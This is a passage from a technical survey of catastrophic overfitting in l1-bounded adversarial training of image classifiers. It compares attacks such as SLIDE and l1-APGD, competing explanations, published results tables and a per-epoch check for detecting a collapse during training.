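Maini and colleagues had trouble with l1-only training a year or two earlier, also on CIFAR-10 at radius 12. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, using 50 steps of their l1 attack. To test it, they ran the same attack for 100 steps and added two gradient-free attacks. The salt-and-pepper attack turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The pointwise attack starts from an altered image that the network misclassifies and restores the original values one at a time, as long as the image stays misclassified. They ran each of the three attacks with ten random restarts on 1,000 test images.

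Their results for networks trained on a single norm show how misleading the training attack can be:

| Test at l1 radius 12 | Trained on l1 | Trained on l2 | Trained on l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 73.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| l1 PGD | 69.1% | 49.2% | 16.5% |
| Salt and pepper | 35.5% | 74.2% | 63.4% |
| Pointwise | 8.4% | 62.4% | 49.6% |
| Worst case over all three | 7.9% | 46.6% | 16.0% |

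The l1-trained network did best under l1 PGD and worst on all other measures. Its accuracy over all three attacks was only 7.9%, half that of a network never trained on l1 perturbations.

This training attack changed a random number of coordinates at each step instead of a fixed share, which was evidently not enough to prevent the failure. But the range of 5 to 20 is narrow and lies entirely below SLIDE's default, so the result is weak evidence about how a much wider range would perform.

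Training on this attack does not always fail. Maini and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with nearly the same attack at radius 10, and its accuracy was 74.6% under l1 PGD, 97.7% under salt and pepper, 89.1% under the pointwise attack and 70.0% over all three. The dataset, network architecture and some attack settings differed between the two experiments, so the comparison does not identify what went wrong on CIFAR-10.

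The CIFAR-10 figures are for a finished network, so they also can't show when it failed. The network may have lost its robustness within an epoch or two, as in the SLIDE run, or it may never have had much. The only gradient-based l1 attack in the evaluation was the one used in training, so we can't tell whether a better one would have found the same weaknesses as the pointwise attack or whether the gradients were useless to any such attack. Croce and Hein describe the outcome as severe gradient masking, which fits the numbers but is an interpretation of them.

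*Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports a milder case. Its method trains one network against several norms, with separate normalisation statistics for each type of perturbation, and one of the comparisons is a network trained only against l1. The paper evaluates at radius 12 on CIFAR-10 with l1 PGD and the Brendel and Bethge attack. The second attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. It uses gradients at that boundary, so masking around the clean image should interfere with it less.

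Croce and Hein report that the Brendel and Bethge attack more than halved the robust accuracy that PGD had measured for the l1-only network. The drop is usually much smaller for networks trained on l1 perturbations. In their own tests with ten restarts, the same attack lowered the accuracy of four such networks by only 3 to 6 points compared with SLIDE.

A weak PGD attack could still explain part of the drop, since the two papers may have run PGD with different settings. Liu and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to check for gradient masking in the l2 and l∞ norms, but both of their l1 attacks need gradients. Their l1-only network might therefore have been even less robust than the Brendel and Bethge attack indicated.

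According to Croce and Hein, Tramèr and Boneh noticed while developing SLIDE that training with a fixed k led to overfitting. They responded by using 20 steps and drawing k at random between 0.5% and 20%.

With both changes, their l1-trained CIFAR-10 network seems to have been robust at a radius of about 7.8. Its worst-case accuracy was 66.2% across SLIDE with 100 steps and 20 restarts, EAD, and the gradient-free pointwise attack. That is 0.4 points lower than under SLIDE or EAD alone, whereas the pointwise attack had lowered the accuracy of Maini and colleagues' network by about 60 points.

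The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that a wide random range of update shares prevents the failure and a narrow one doesn't. Tramèr and Boneh used a larger network and a radius about a third smaller. They also randomized k and added steps at the same time, so either change or the combination could explain the benefit. The extra steps are probably not enough by themselves, since Maini and colleagues trained with 50. A proper test of the remedy would train at radius 12 with random k and only ten steps, then evaluate with l1-APGD.

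### Detecting the collapse during training

The collapse does not show up in accuracy measured with the training attack, because every failed search for an adversarial example counts as a correct answer, even when the search fails only because the attack has stopped working.

Measuring the same accuracy on unseen images does not reveal the collapse. In the SLIDE run it stayed high on the test set too, because the search fails there for the same reason. Detecting that a network has adapted to its training attack requires testing it with a different attack, just as detecting that it has memorised its training images requires unseen images.

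Running the training attack for longer may not expose the collapse either. For their evaluation, Maini and colleagues raised the number of steps from 50 to 100 and added ten random restarts, but their failed network still kept 69.1% accuracy. A longer run does work in the l∞ case, where repeating the same sign-based step a few times exposes a network that has collapsed under FGSM. For l1 training, the safer check is an attack that chooses its coordinates differently.

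To detect the collapse, the trainer can run 100-step l1-APGD on a fixed batch of images after every epoch and plot the model's accuracy beside its accuracy under the training attack. If accuracy under l1-APGD drops sharply while the other stays high, the trainer can stop and restore the weights saved before the drop. Wong and colleagues used the same early-stopping check for FGSM training, with PGD instead of an l1 attack.

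The check adds about 2% to the computation in each epoch it is run. One epoch of ten-step training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 500,000 gradient computations for the attack and 50,000 for the weights, counting one per image. Attacking 128 images for 100 steps adds 12,800. With so few images, the measured accuracy could easily be off by 9 points in either direction, but that is precise enough to detect a fall to near zero. Detecting the slower loss of a few points would take a larger sample.

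l1-APGD also relies on gradients, so masking can weaken it too. Of Croce and Hein's twelve networks, the masked one kept 41.4% accuracy under l1-APGD and 33.3% under SLIDE, but only 20.2% under their l1-Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. On the other eleven networks, l1-Square was weaker than both gradient-based attacks, as one would expect without heavy masking. l1-Square queries the network 5,000 times per image, so it suits an occasional check or a final test better than use in every epoch.

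The choice of gradient-free attack also matters. The pointwise attack revealed the weakness of the l1-trained network of Maini and colleagues, but it left Croce and Hein's masked network with 36.2% accuracy, slightly more than SLIDE did.

Another possible warning sign is a very small drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under the training attack, which can be checked without running any other attack. In the failed CIFAR-10 network of Maini and colleagues, the drop was just 4.2 points, even with the attack at its longer test setting. Their l2- and l∞-trained networks dropped 28 and 33 points under their own kinds of attack, and their apparently healthy l1-trained MNIST network dropped 25. A very small drop at a large radius is suspicious, but one failed network is not enough to set a threshold. Such a drop is a reason to run a stronger attack immediately, though that attack should be run even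 if the drop looks normal.

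## Proposed explanations of the collapse

In 2021 Croce and Hein wrote that they had no final explanation for the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, still called the mechanism of catastrophic overfitting elusive in l∞ training, which researchers have studied far more than l1 training. Several explanations have been proposed, but only two come from l1 experiments. The others need to be adapted somewhat before l1 training runs can be used to test them.

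### Too little variety in density

Croce and Hein suspect that the standard l1 attack produces perturbations of roughly the same density every time, so the network learns to resist only that narrow range and never trains on the rest of the allowed set. They think l1-APGD avoids the problem because it varies the density from image to image and finds perturbations with a higher loss.

If this hypothesis is right, any fixed update share k should put the network at risk of collapse. Croce and Hein's own results fit that prediction badly, because SLIDE training did not collapse with k = 0.05, which is just as fixed as k = 0.01. The hypothesis could still hold if the projection removes a varying number of the small changes, so that ten steps of 154 coordinates each (k = 0.05) produce a wider spread of densities than ten steps of 31 (k = 0.01). This is a guess, since Croce and Hein do not report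 the densities of their training perturbations.

The success of l1-APGD doesn't identify the cause of the collapse either. When Croce and Hein used it for training, they set its initial update share to 0.05, so its first step changes as many coordinates as the version of SLIDE that did not collapse. The benefit could come from the variety, the dense start or the exact projection.

SLIDE's approximate projection may also contribute to the collapse. It is least accurate for steps on fewer than about 50 coordinates, which includes k = 0.01 but not k = 0.05, so raising k may have reduced the projection error as well as making the perturbations denser. Training on SLIDE with k = 0.01 and the exact projection would separate the two effects. If the network still collapsed, the projection could not be the main cause.

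### A bias towards sparse perturbations

*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the collapse to coordinate descent, its term for updates that select the few coordinates with the largest gradients. The paper argues that these updates have a strong bias towards sparse perturbations, so the network overfits to them and becomes vulnerable to relatively dense ones.

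Their alternative is an ordinary l2 step followed by the l1 projection, written Π here:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big).$$

This step changes every coordinate that has a nonzero gradient. Jiang and colleagues report that training with it does not collapse.

That result supports their diagnosis but does not rule out other explanations. After an l2 step, the number of changed coordinates that survive soft thresholding depends on the shape of the gradient, so the density of the perturbation varies from image to image. This variation should also help if Croce and Hein's hypothesis is correct.

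The earlier training runs at radius 12 are more useful for distinguishing the two explanations, because they happen to include both sparse and dense steps, each with and without variation.

| Training attack | Coordinates per step | Does the number vary? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, k = 0.01 | 31 | No | Collapse to near 0% under l1-APGD |
| Maini and colleagues | 5 to 20 | Yes | 7.9% in the worst case over three attacks |
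| SLIDE, k = 0.05 | 154 | No | No collapse, around 50% |
| l1-APGD | 154 at first | Yes | No collapse, 59.7% in the worst case over five attacks |

Both runs with sparse steps failed and neither run with dense steps did, whether or not the number of coordinates varied. This suggests that the density of the steps matters more than variation in the number of coordinates. But the four runs also differ in their number of steps, projection and training schedule, and a fourfold range such as 5 to 20 coordinates may be too narrow to count as variation.

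The table also shows that coordinate descent can't be the whole cause, because l1-APGD takes coordinate steps too and training on it works. If coordinate steps contribute to the collapse, it must be because they change too few coordinates.

The other half of the diagnosis, that the collapsed network is weak against denser perturbations, has a counterexample. The pointwise attack, which was originally designed to change as few values as possible, cut the accuracy of Maini and colleagues' l1-trained network to 8.4%. The training attack's fifty steps, each changing 5 to 20 coordinates, can alter several hundred values, so its perturbations were quite possibly denser than those of the pointwise attack. The network may have been weak against sparser perturbations, larger changes in single values, or almost anything that the training attack did not produce.

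One could determine which explanation fits a given network by saving the network after the collapse and attacking it with perturbations that change a fixed number of coordinates, say 12, 30, 150 and 1,000, using several search methods for each number. Jiang and colleagues' explanation predicts that accuracy falls as more coordinates are changed, while Croce and Hein's predicts that it falls when either more or fewer are changed than in training.

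### Local nonlinearity

A linear model cannot be vulnerable to dense perturbations alone. The sparsest perturbation of a given l1 size does the most damage to such a model, so one that resists every sparse perturbation also resists the dense ones. The same holds for any loss that is convex over the allowed set, because a convex function on such a set reaches its maximum at a corner. At the corners of the part of the l1 ball inside the box, every changed value except at most one has moved all the way to 0 or 1, so the perturbation is sparse.

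So either the collapsed network is also vulnerable to sparse perturbations that SLIDE fails to find, or its loss is concave somewhere inside the allowed set. As a toy example of the second case, suppose each changed value raises the loss by the size of its change, up to 0.05. Moving twelve values by 1 and moving 240 values by 0.05 both give a perturbation with an l1 norm of 12, but the first raises the loss by only 0.6 and the second raises it by 12.

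Bending in the opposite direction produces the opposite weakness. The MNIST networks of Tramèr and Boneh ignored pixel values below a threshold, so many small changes had no effect but a few large ones did. A network can thus become insensitive to perturbations of whichever density it trains on, and whether it is then vulnerable to sparse or dense perturbations depends on which changes it has learnt to ignore.

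The main explanation from l∞ training is that the network becomes highly nonlinear around the training images. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that catastrophic overfitting can happen even in a network with a single convolutional layer and only a few filters. In an extreme case, one filter is enough to make the network highly nonlinear around an image. They proposed a penalty called GradAlign, which is high when the gradient points in different directions at different places inside the allowed set. With this penalty, FGSM training also worked at larger l∞ radii.

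Mehouachi and Jabari put the connection between nonlinearity and single-step attacks into a formula. If the loss is locally convex, the worst perturbation in an l2 ball lies on the edge and points in the direction of the gradient at the perturbed image:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x L(x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta^*)\|_2}.$$

The perturbation appears on both sides, so an attack has to find it by guessing, recomputing the gradient and guessing again. This procedure converges if

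$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x^2 L\|}{\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2} < 1,$$

where the numerator contains the curvature of the loss. Trouble starts when the radius is large, the loss curves strongly or the gradient at the clean image is small. If the gradient points the same way at both ends of the first step, the first guess is already right. GradAlign encourages that condition. The derivation needs a convex loss, however, and the mid-range peaks that Huang and colleagues saw during a collapse break that assumption.

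SLIDE recomputes its gradient ten times per image, which should help, but each step moves a selected coordinate by 0.1, about three times the l∞ radius of 8/255. The gradient at the start of a step does not reflect any capping or thresholding that occurs within a change of that size.

Local nonlinearity can also explain why the run with k = 0.05 was safer. A step of l1 size 3.06 has a Euclidean length of 0.55 when spread over 31 coordinates, but only 0.25 when spread over 154. If Croce and Hein kept the l1 step size the same, the denser steps were also shorter in Euclidean length, and linear approximations are better over short distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion credited the random start in FGSM training with a similar effect. Raising k while keeping the Euclidean step length fixed would show whether density or step length was responsible.

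A more direct test is to apply remedies for nonlinearity to l1 training. Jiang and colleagues' comparison includes two, FGSM-RS and NuAT. FGSM-RS is the single-step method with a random start, adapted to l1, and NuAT penalises large differences between a network's outputs on clean and altered images. The researchers measured accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 12 on CIFAR-10 and radius 6 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

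| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% | 33.23% |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 33.19% |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 36.46% |

GradAlign made no difference, while NuAT gained 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. It's hard to conclude from this that nonlinearity is irrelevant to l1 training. Aligned gradients may be the wrong goal in an l1 ball, where perturbations can change single values by a large amount, and smooth outputs may be a better one. Scores of 36% also don't look like those of collapsed networks. If they come from weights saved before a collapse, they are little evidence of how well GradAlign prevents one.

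### Wrong magnitudes or wrong locations

A perturbation can be bad because it changes the right values by the wrong amounts or because it changes the wrong values. Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse in l∞ training to wrong amounts. Like Wong and colleagues, they hold that training on full-length FGSM steps leaves the network vulnerable to shorter changes in the same direction.

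Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different threat model. An l0 bound limits how many pixels an attacker may change, but not how much each pixel may change within the valid range of values. Single-step training also collapses under this bound, and they attribute the collapse to the attack changing the wrong pixels.

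Zhong and colleagues base their argument partly on an interpolation test. They take a perturbation from the single-step attack and examine points on the line between the clean image and the perturbed one. These points change the same pixels in the same directions and differ only in magnitude. If magnitude were the problem, as in the l∞ case, some of the weaker perturbations should fool the collapsed network. They conclude that adjusting the magnitude does not repair the attack, so the fault must lie in the choice of pixels.

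An l1 attacker chooses both how far to move each value, as in the l∞ case, and which values to change, as in the l0 case. Errors in the two choices are linked, because moving one value too far leaves less of the budget for the others. In the toy example above, moving twelve values by 1 is an error of magnitude for those twelve and an error of location for the 228 others that the attack should have changed.

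The limited evidence points more towards location. SLIDE takes several steps to reach the edge of the l1 ball, so unlike FGSM it computes gradients at weaker perturbations. Maini and colleagues' attack takes even smaller steps. Running it for longer did not expose their failed network, but the pointwise attack, which doesn't use gradients to choose its coordinates, did. The comparison is imperfect because the pointwise attack can also produce larger changes in individual values.

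The l1 collapse resembles the l0 collapse only in part. Zhong and colleagues report that existing fast training methods for the other norms do not properly solve the l0 collapse, although searching at more than one radius reduces the location problem to some extent. The geometry suggests why l0 should be harder. The l1 ball is convex, so an attack can gradually shift its budget from one group of values to another without leaving the allowed set. The l0 ball is not convex. If two perturbations each change the maximum number of pixels and have no pixels in common, their midpoint changes twice as many pixels as the limit allows.

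Repeating the interpolation test on a network that collapsed during SLIDE training would take only a few forward passes per image. If a scaled-down SLIDE perturbation fooled the network at some intermediate magnitude, the l1 collapse would resemble the l∞ case. If every scaled-down perturbation failed while l1-APGD succeeded, the collapse would resemble the l0 case, and a remedy would have to change which coordinates the training attack selects.

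### A rougher loss surface

The explanations so far concern the attacker's search for a perturbation. An earlier version of the l0 paper, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, adds one about the trainer's search for weights. As the weights change, the worst perturbation of an image also changes, and may do so suddenly.

Take two nearby sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations of the same image for each. In outline, Lemma 3.4 of the paper bounds the difference between the two gradients that the trainer would follow:

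$$\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1, x+\delta_1) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta_2, x+\delta_2)\| \;\le\; A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|.$$

The constants A and B bound how fast the gradient with respect to the weights can change when the weights or the image change. The two terms come from moving between the two points in two steps, through an intermediate point with weights θ₂ and perturbation δ₁. The first step changes only the weights, and the second changes only the image.

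The first term shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second may not. If two very different perturbations are almost equally damaging, a tiny weight update can make the attacker switch from one to the other, which makes the gradient jump. The jump can grow with the distance between the two perturbations, so a threat model that allows distant perturbations can have a rougher loss surface.

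Two allowed perturbations can differ by at most 1 in any value, because both altered images must stay inside the box. The limits below show how far apart two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image can be, with 360 values representing 120 freely changed pixels. They include an l1 radius of 24 because Jiang and colleagues train at twice the test radius.

| Allowed set | Radius | Largest Euclidean distance | Largest l1 distance |
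|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 360 values | 26.8 | 720 |
| l1 | 24 | 6.9 | 48 |
| l1 | 12 | 4.9 | 24 |
| l∞ | 8/255 | 3.5 | 193 |
| l2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 55 |

The l0 set is the widest in both Euclidean and l1 distance, which agrees with Zhong and colleagues' theoretical and experimental finding that l0 training has the roughest loss surface of the four. The l1 set is second widest in Euclidean distance but narrowest in l1 distance. The constant B also depends on which distance is used, so the widths alone do not show that l1 training has a rougher loss surface than l∞ training.

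These are also upper limits on the size of a jump. If a network's worst perturbation moved smoothly as the network learned, the loss would be smooth for any allowed set of perturbations, and the bound would be loose.

A stronger reason to doubt that roughness alone explains the l1 collapse is that changing the attack prevented it at the same radius, and so with the same limits in the lemma. The lemma concerns the true worst perturbations, which depend on the network and the allowed set, not on the attack. Zhong and colleagues claim only that a rough surface can aggravate catastrophic overfitting. Roughness could make l1 training more sensitive to a poor attack, with the attack still determining whether a particular run fails.

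### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari look at the shape of the gradient. They observed that single-step training collapses more readily under l∞ than under l2, and they built a family of attacks that runs continuously from one to the other. The single-step lp perturbation is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

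At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the gradient rescaled to length ε. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0, which flattens the differences between coordinates until every change has size ε, as in FGSM. Their theory covers p from 2 upwards, but the steepest-step formula itself also works between 1 and 2, where the exponent exceeds 1 and exaggerates the differences. With g = (5, 3, −2, 1) and ε = 1, it gives:

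| p | Step |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | (0.997, 0.006, −0.000, 0.000) |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.48, −0.32, 0.16) |
| 4 | (0.85, 0.72, −0.63, 0.50) |
| ∞ | (1, 1, −1, 1) |

They measure the concentration of a gradient with the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how many places an electron is spread over. The version that matters here is

$$\mathrm{PR}_1(g) = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2.$$

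The ratio equals 1 when only one coordinate of the gradient is nonzero and d when all d coordinates have equal magnitude, so one can read it as an effective number of coordinates. For the example, it is 11²/39, or about 3.1 out of 4.

The participation ratio also gives the angle between the l2 step and the FGSM step:

$$\cos\theta = \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}.$$

In the example the angle is 28 degrees. For a CIFAR-10 gradient with a participation ratio of 31, it is 84 degrees, so the FGSM step is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. FGSM then changes all 3,072 values by the full radius, although only a few dozen matter much to the linear approximation. Mehouachi and Jabari hypothesize that collapse occurs when concentrated gradients are combined with l∞ bounds. As a remedy, they choose p for each gradient, with lower values for more concentrated gradients.

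They report that concentration tracks the onset of collapse, and that in l∞ training the gradient norm rises at the same time. Both are correlations. A network that has learnt to make the training attack fail may well develop unusual gradients as a result, so the concentration could be a symptom of collapse rather than its cause. The adaptive method is better evidence because it intervenes on p and achieves competitive robustness without noise or a penalty term.

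The comparison that prompted the hypothesis is seriously confounded by perturbation length. It pairs l∞ training at radius 8/255 with l2 training at radius 32/255. An FGSM perturbation at that l∞ radius has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 14 times the l2 perturbation's length of 0.125. Training with such short l2 perturbations might avoid collapse simply because they are short, whatever the norm. Varying p at a fixed radius of 8/255 has the same problem, because the greatest possible Euclidean length, $\varepsilon d^{1/2-1/p}$, rises from 0.03 at p = 2 to 0.64 at p = 8 and 1.35 at p = 32. Perturbation length alone could therefore explain Mehouachi and Jabari's findings that training at low p avoided collapse but gave less robustness, and that p values of 32 and above delayed collapse without removing the risk.

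### Why l1 and l∞ could both be worse than l2

Jiang and colleagues find l1 training more prone to collapse than either l2 or l∞ training. This conflicts with the idea that the risk simply rises with p, which Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison of l2 with l∞ might suggest, because l1 training should then be the safest.

One way to reconcile these results is to compare the angles between the steps and the gradient. An l2 step points exactly along the gradient, but steps for smaller or larger p can deviate from it. FGSM deviates most when the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates, whereas a step on a few coordinates deviates most when the gradient is spread out. If all 3,072 coordinates have gradients of the same size, a SLIDE step on 31 of them makes an angle of 84 degrees with the gradient. FGSM makes the same angle when the participation ratio is 31, because the cosine is the square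 root of 31/3,072 in both cases.

On this view, the risk of collapse is lowest near p = 2 and rises towards p = 1 and p = ∞. Raising SLIDE's update share to 0.05 reduces the angle in the evenly spread case from 84 to 77 degrees, a small change in the right direction. The two proposed remedies are also consistent with this view. Jiang and colleagues replace the coordinate step with an l2 step, and Mehouachi and Jabari move FGSM towards an l2 step when its angle to the gradient gets large. But a large angle is not itself an error, because FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear model under an l∞ bound, whatever its angle. The angle can matter only if moving away from the gradient makes an attack more fragile once the loss stops being linear, which is plausible but unproven.

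Differences in the customary radii could also reconcile these findings. Ordered from largest to smallest by the maximum Euclidean distance between allowed perturbations, the threat models are l0, l1, l∞ and l2. This order matches the reported difficulty of training wherever the papers compare them. Nobody chose the radii to make training equally hard, so part of the apparent effect of the norm may be an effect of size. Size matters even within a single norm, since Wong and colleagues' FGSM runs collapsed once the step grew too long. But size can't fully explain the collapse for l1, because changing the update share at a fixed radius was enough to prevent it.

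The two explanations lead to different predictions for single-step l2 training at a radius of 1.74, where perturbations have the same l2 length as those of FGSM at 8/255. If the collapse depends on the angle, training should remain stable, because the step still follows the gradient. If it depends on length, training should collapse about as readily as l∞ training does.

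## Multi-step training with box-aware and adaptive attacks

When Croce and Hein switched their training attack from SLIDE to l1-APGD, training did not collapse. Both attacks move a selected group of coordinates by equal amounts along the signs of their gradients. But l1-APGD adjusts the group's size and the step length during the attack, and it projects exactly onto the intersection of the l1 ball and the box.

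### How l1-APGD chooses its steps

The user sets only the radius ε and the number of steps N. The attack revises its update share k and step size η every 0.04N steps, rounded up, which means every four steps in a 100-step attack and every step in the ten-step version used for training. It also stores the best point so far, the allowed image with the highest loss.

For testing, k starts at 0.2, so the first step changes 614 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. For training, Croce and Hein started at 0.05, or 154 coordinates. At each revision the attack counts the coordinates that differ between the best point and the clean image x and sets

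$$k = \frac{\|x_{\text{best}} - x\|_0}{1.5\,d}.$$

The next step therefore changes two-thirds as many coordinates as the best perturbation does.

The step size starts at ε, so one step can use the whole radius. SLIDE needs at least four. At each revision, the attack compares the new update share with the previous one:

$$\eta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(\eta/1.5,\; \varepsilon/10) & \text{if } k_{\text{new}}/k_{\text{old}} \ge 0.95,\\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

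Croce and Hein reason that if the best perturbation has stopped getting sparser, its density is probably about right and the steps are too long to improve it. If it is still getting sparser, the attack is moving into a different part of the allowed set, where long steps are useful again. Whenever a revision sets η to ε, the attack also resumes from the best point.

A ten-step training attack at radius 12 shows how the rules interact. Suppose that no pixel value reaches 0 or 1 and that every step raises the loss. The first step moves 154 coordinates by 0.078 each, so the second will change 102. If those 102 are all among the original 154, the perturbation grows to twice the radius, and the projection subtracts 0.078 from every coordinate. This returns the 52 unselected coordinates exactly to their original values. As long as the gradients keep agreeing in this way, the attack gets sparser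 at every step:

| Step | Coordinates changed | Size of each change after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 102 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 68 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.40 |

Soon after that, the box constraint stops the process because most pixels can't change much more. If the second step instead selects 102 new coordinates, all 256 perturbed coordinates stay nonzero after the projection. The next step changes 171 coordinates, and the step size falls from 12 to 8. The density of the final perturbation therefore depends on how consistently the gradients for that image point to the same coordinates.

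Croce and Hein found that the last steps of l1-APGD changed on the order of 2ε coordinates, or about 24, although the algorithm doesn't enforce this number. This is close to the 24.7 that their theory gives for the steepest step on a random image. They also found that the exact projection helps l1-APGD considerably more than it helps the older attacks. This makes sense because a full-length step from the edge of the l1 ball can overshoot by as much as the whole radius, so the projection has far more to correct. On the two CIFAR-10 networks in this comparison, 25 steps of l1-APGD were more effective than 100 steps of SLIDE or of the attack by Maini and colleagues.

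A second version of l1-APGD spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, projecting the result onto the smaller set each time the radius shrinks. The most damaging perturbations tend to lie on the corners and edges of the l1 ball of radius ε, and a search confined to that ball may take many steps to find them. The same points are in the interior of a larger ball, where they are easier to reach. Croce and Hein used the multi-radius version for all their evaluations and the single-radius version for training.

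### Networks trained on l1-APGD

Croce and Hein trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, for 100 epochs at radius 12. They used random crops and flips of the images and a cyclic learning rate that peaked at 0.1. They replaced the usual ReLU activation function, whose slope jumps at zero, with softplus, a smooth approximation to it.

The finished network classified 87.1% of clean test images correctly. Under l1-AutoAttack, its accuracy was 60.3% at radius 12 and 70.6% at radius 8. These figures come from 1,000 test images, so sampling error alone could shift them by about 3 points in either direction. The runner-up in the comparison reached 51.9% at radius 12. It and the other two competing models with any l1 training were also trained to resist l2 and l∞ perturbations, so the network's lead of about 8 points partly reflects an easier task.

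One year later, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) improved on this result without training from scratch. Croce and Hein took a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 already trained to resist l∞ perturbations, and trained it on l1 perturbations for three epochs. They reported the best l1 robustness on CIFAR-10 at the time, although such l∞-trained networks start with little or no l1 robustness. Three epochs may be too few for a collapse, which took roughly ten epochs in the SLIDE run, though a network that is already robust could behave differently.

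Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of multi-step training in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. They trained five networks against ten-step APGD on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with l1 perturbations of radius 12, and varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual choice in adversarial training. AdamW rescales the update of each weight separately, and Muon makes the update of each weight matrix nearly orthogonal, which prevents a few directions from dominating it.

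| Network, trained on l1 only | Parameters | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 11 million | 53.20% | 49.68% | 57.57% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 51.04% | 49.41% | 58.15% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 193 million | 54.45% | 50.30% | 59.95% |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 86 million | 43.06% | 15.66% | 34.79% |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 303 million | 28.23% | 13.02% | 39.09% |

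The table gives l1 accuracy at the end of training. The paper also reports a "best" checkpoint for each run, but Yan and colleagues chose it by l∞ robustness, which is a poor guide to l1 accuracy. For the WideResNet-34-10 trained with SGD, the "best" checkpoint had an l1 accuracy of 33.27%, 18 percentage points below that of the final weights.

Yan and colleagues' highest l1 accuracy is 60.19%, from the selected checkpoint of a WideResNet-34-20 trained with Muon, which also classified 88.53% of clean images correctly. A network with one-seventeenth as many parameters reached about the same l1 accuracy, 60.3%, but the two may not have been tested with equally strong attacks. Yan and colleagues use ten-step APGD by default, and if they also used it to measure robustness, 60.19% is a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than a score under l1-AutoAttack.

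None of the fifteen l1-only runs ended with l1 accuracy near zero. The transformers trained with AdamW scored lowest, but their clean accuracy was also below 30%, so they had barely learnt to classify. A WideResNet-34-20 trained with Muon on a mixture of l1 and l∞ perturbations, with one norm chosen at random for each batch, did lose most of its l1 robustness. Between the selected checkpoint and the end of training, its l1 accuracy fell from 47.68% to 11.10%, while its l2 accuracy stayed at about 61% and its l∞ accuracy dropped by only 2 points. Yan and colleagues call this robust overfitting, but such a large loss, largely confined to one norm, looks more like catastrophic overfitting. Running a strong l1 attack on the training images would help to distinguish the two. In either case, training on l1-APGD does not guarantee lasting l1 robustness, at least when only some of the batches use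 it.

Attacks of this type are still improving. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity made APGD stronger with almost no extra computation by switching loss functions partway through the attack. They tested it only on l∞ and l2 perturbations and did not use it for adversarial training.

### Why l1-APGD training did not collapse

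Croce and Hein left this question for future work. Their two training runs, one on SLIDE and one on l1-APGD, hold several things constant, but the attacks differ in every other respect:

| | SLIDE (collapsed) | l1-APGD (did not collapse) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and radius | CIFAR-10, 12 | CIFAR-10, 12 |
| Steps per attack | 10 | 10 |
| Epochs in the published curves | 30 | 30 |
| Coordinates in the first step | 31 | 154 |
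| Coordinates in later steps | 31 | Two-thirds of those changed in the best point |
| Step size | 3.06 | 12 at first, then between 1.2 and 12 |
| Projection | Approximate | Exact |
| Returns to the best point | No | Yes, whenever η is set to ε |

Croce and Hein do not give the architecture, activation function or learning rate of the SLIDE run. These are probably the same as in the l1-APGD run, but we would need to know whether both networks used softplus to assess an explanation that depends on smoothness.

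The SLIDE run with k = 0.05 avoided the collapse with a fixed update share, a fixed step size and the approximate projection, so none of l1-APGD's refinements is necessary to prevent it. One of them might still be enough to prevent it at k = 0.01.

Both attacks that worked begin by changing 154 coordinates, which suggests that their success depends on a dense start. However, the later steps of l1-APGD can be as sparse as SLIDE's. When the gradients agree, a training attack is down to 30 coordinates by its fifth step. Jiang and colleagues blame the collapse on a general bias towards sparse perturbations, but that bias should then cause trouble for l1-APGD too, unless the dense early steps or the images on which the gradients disagree protect it enough.

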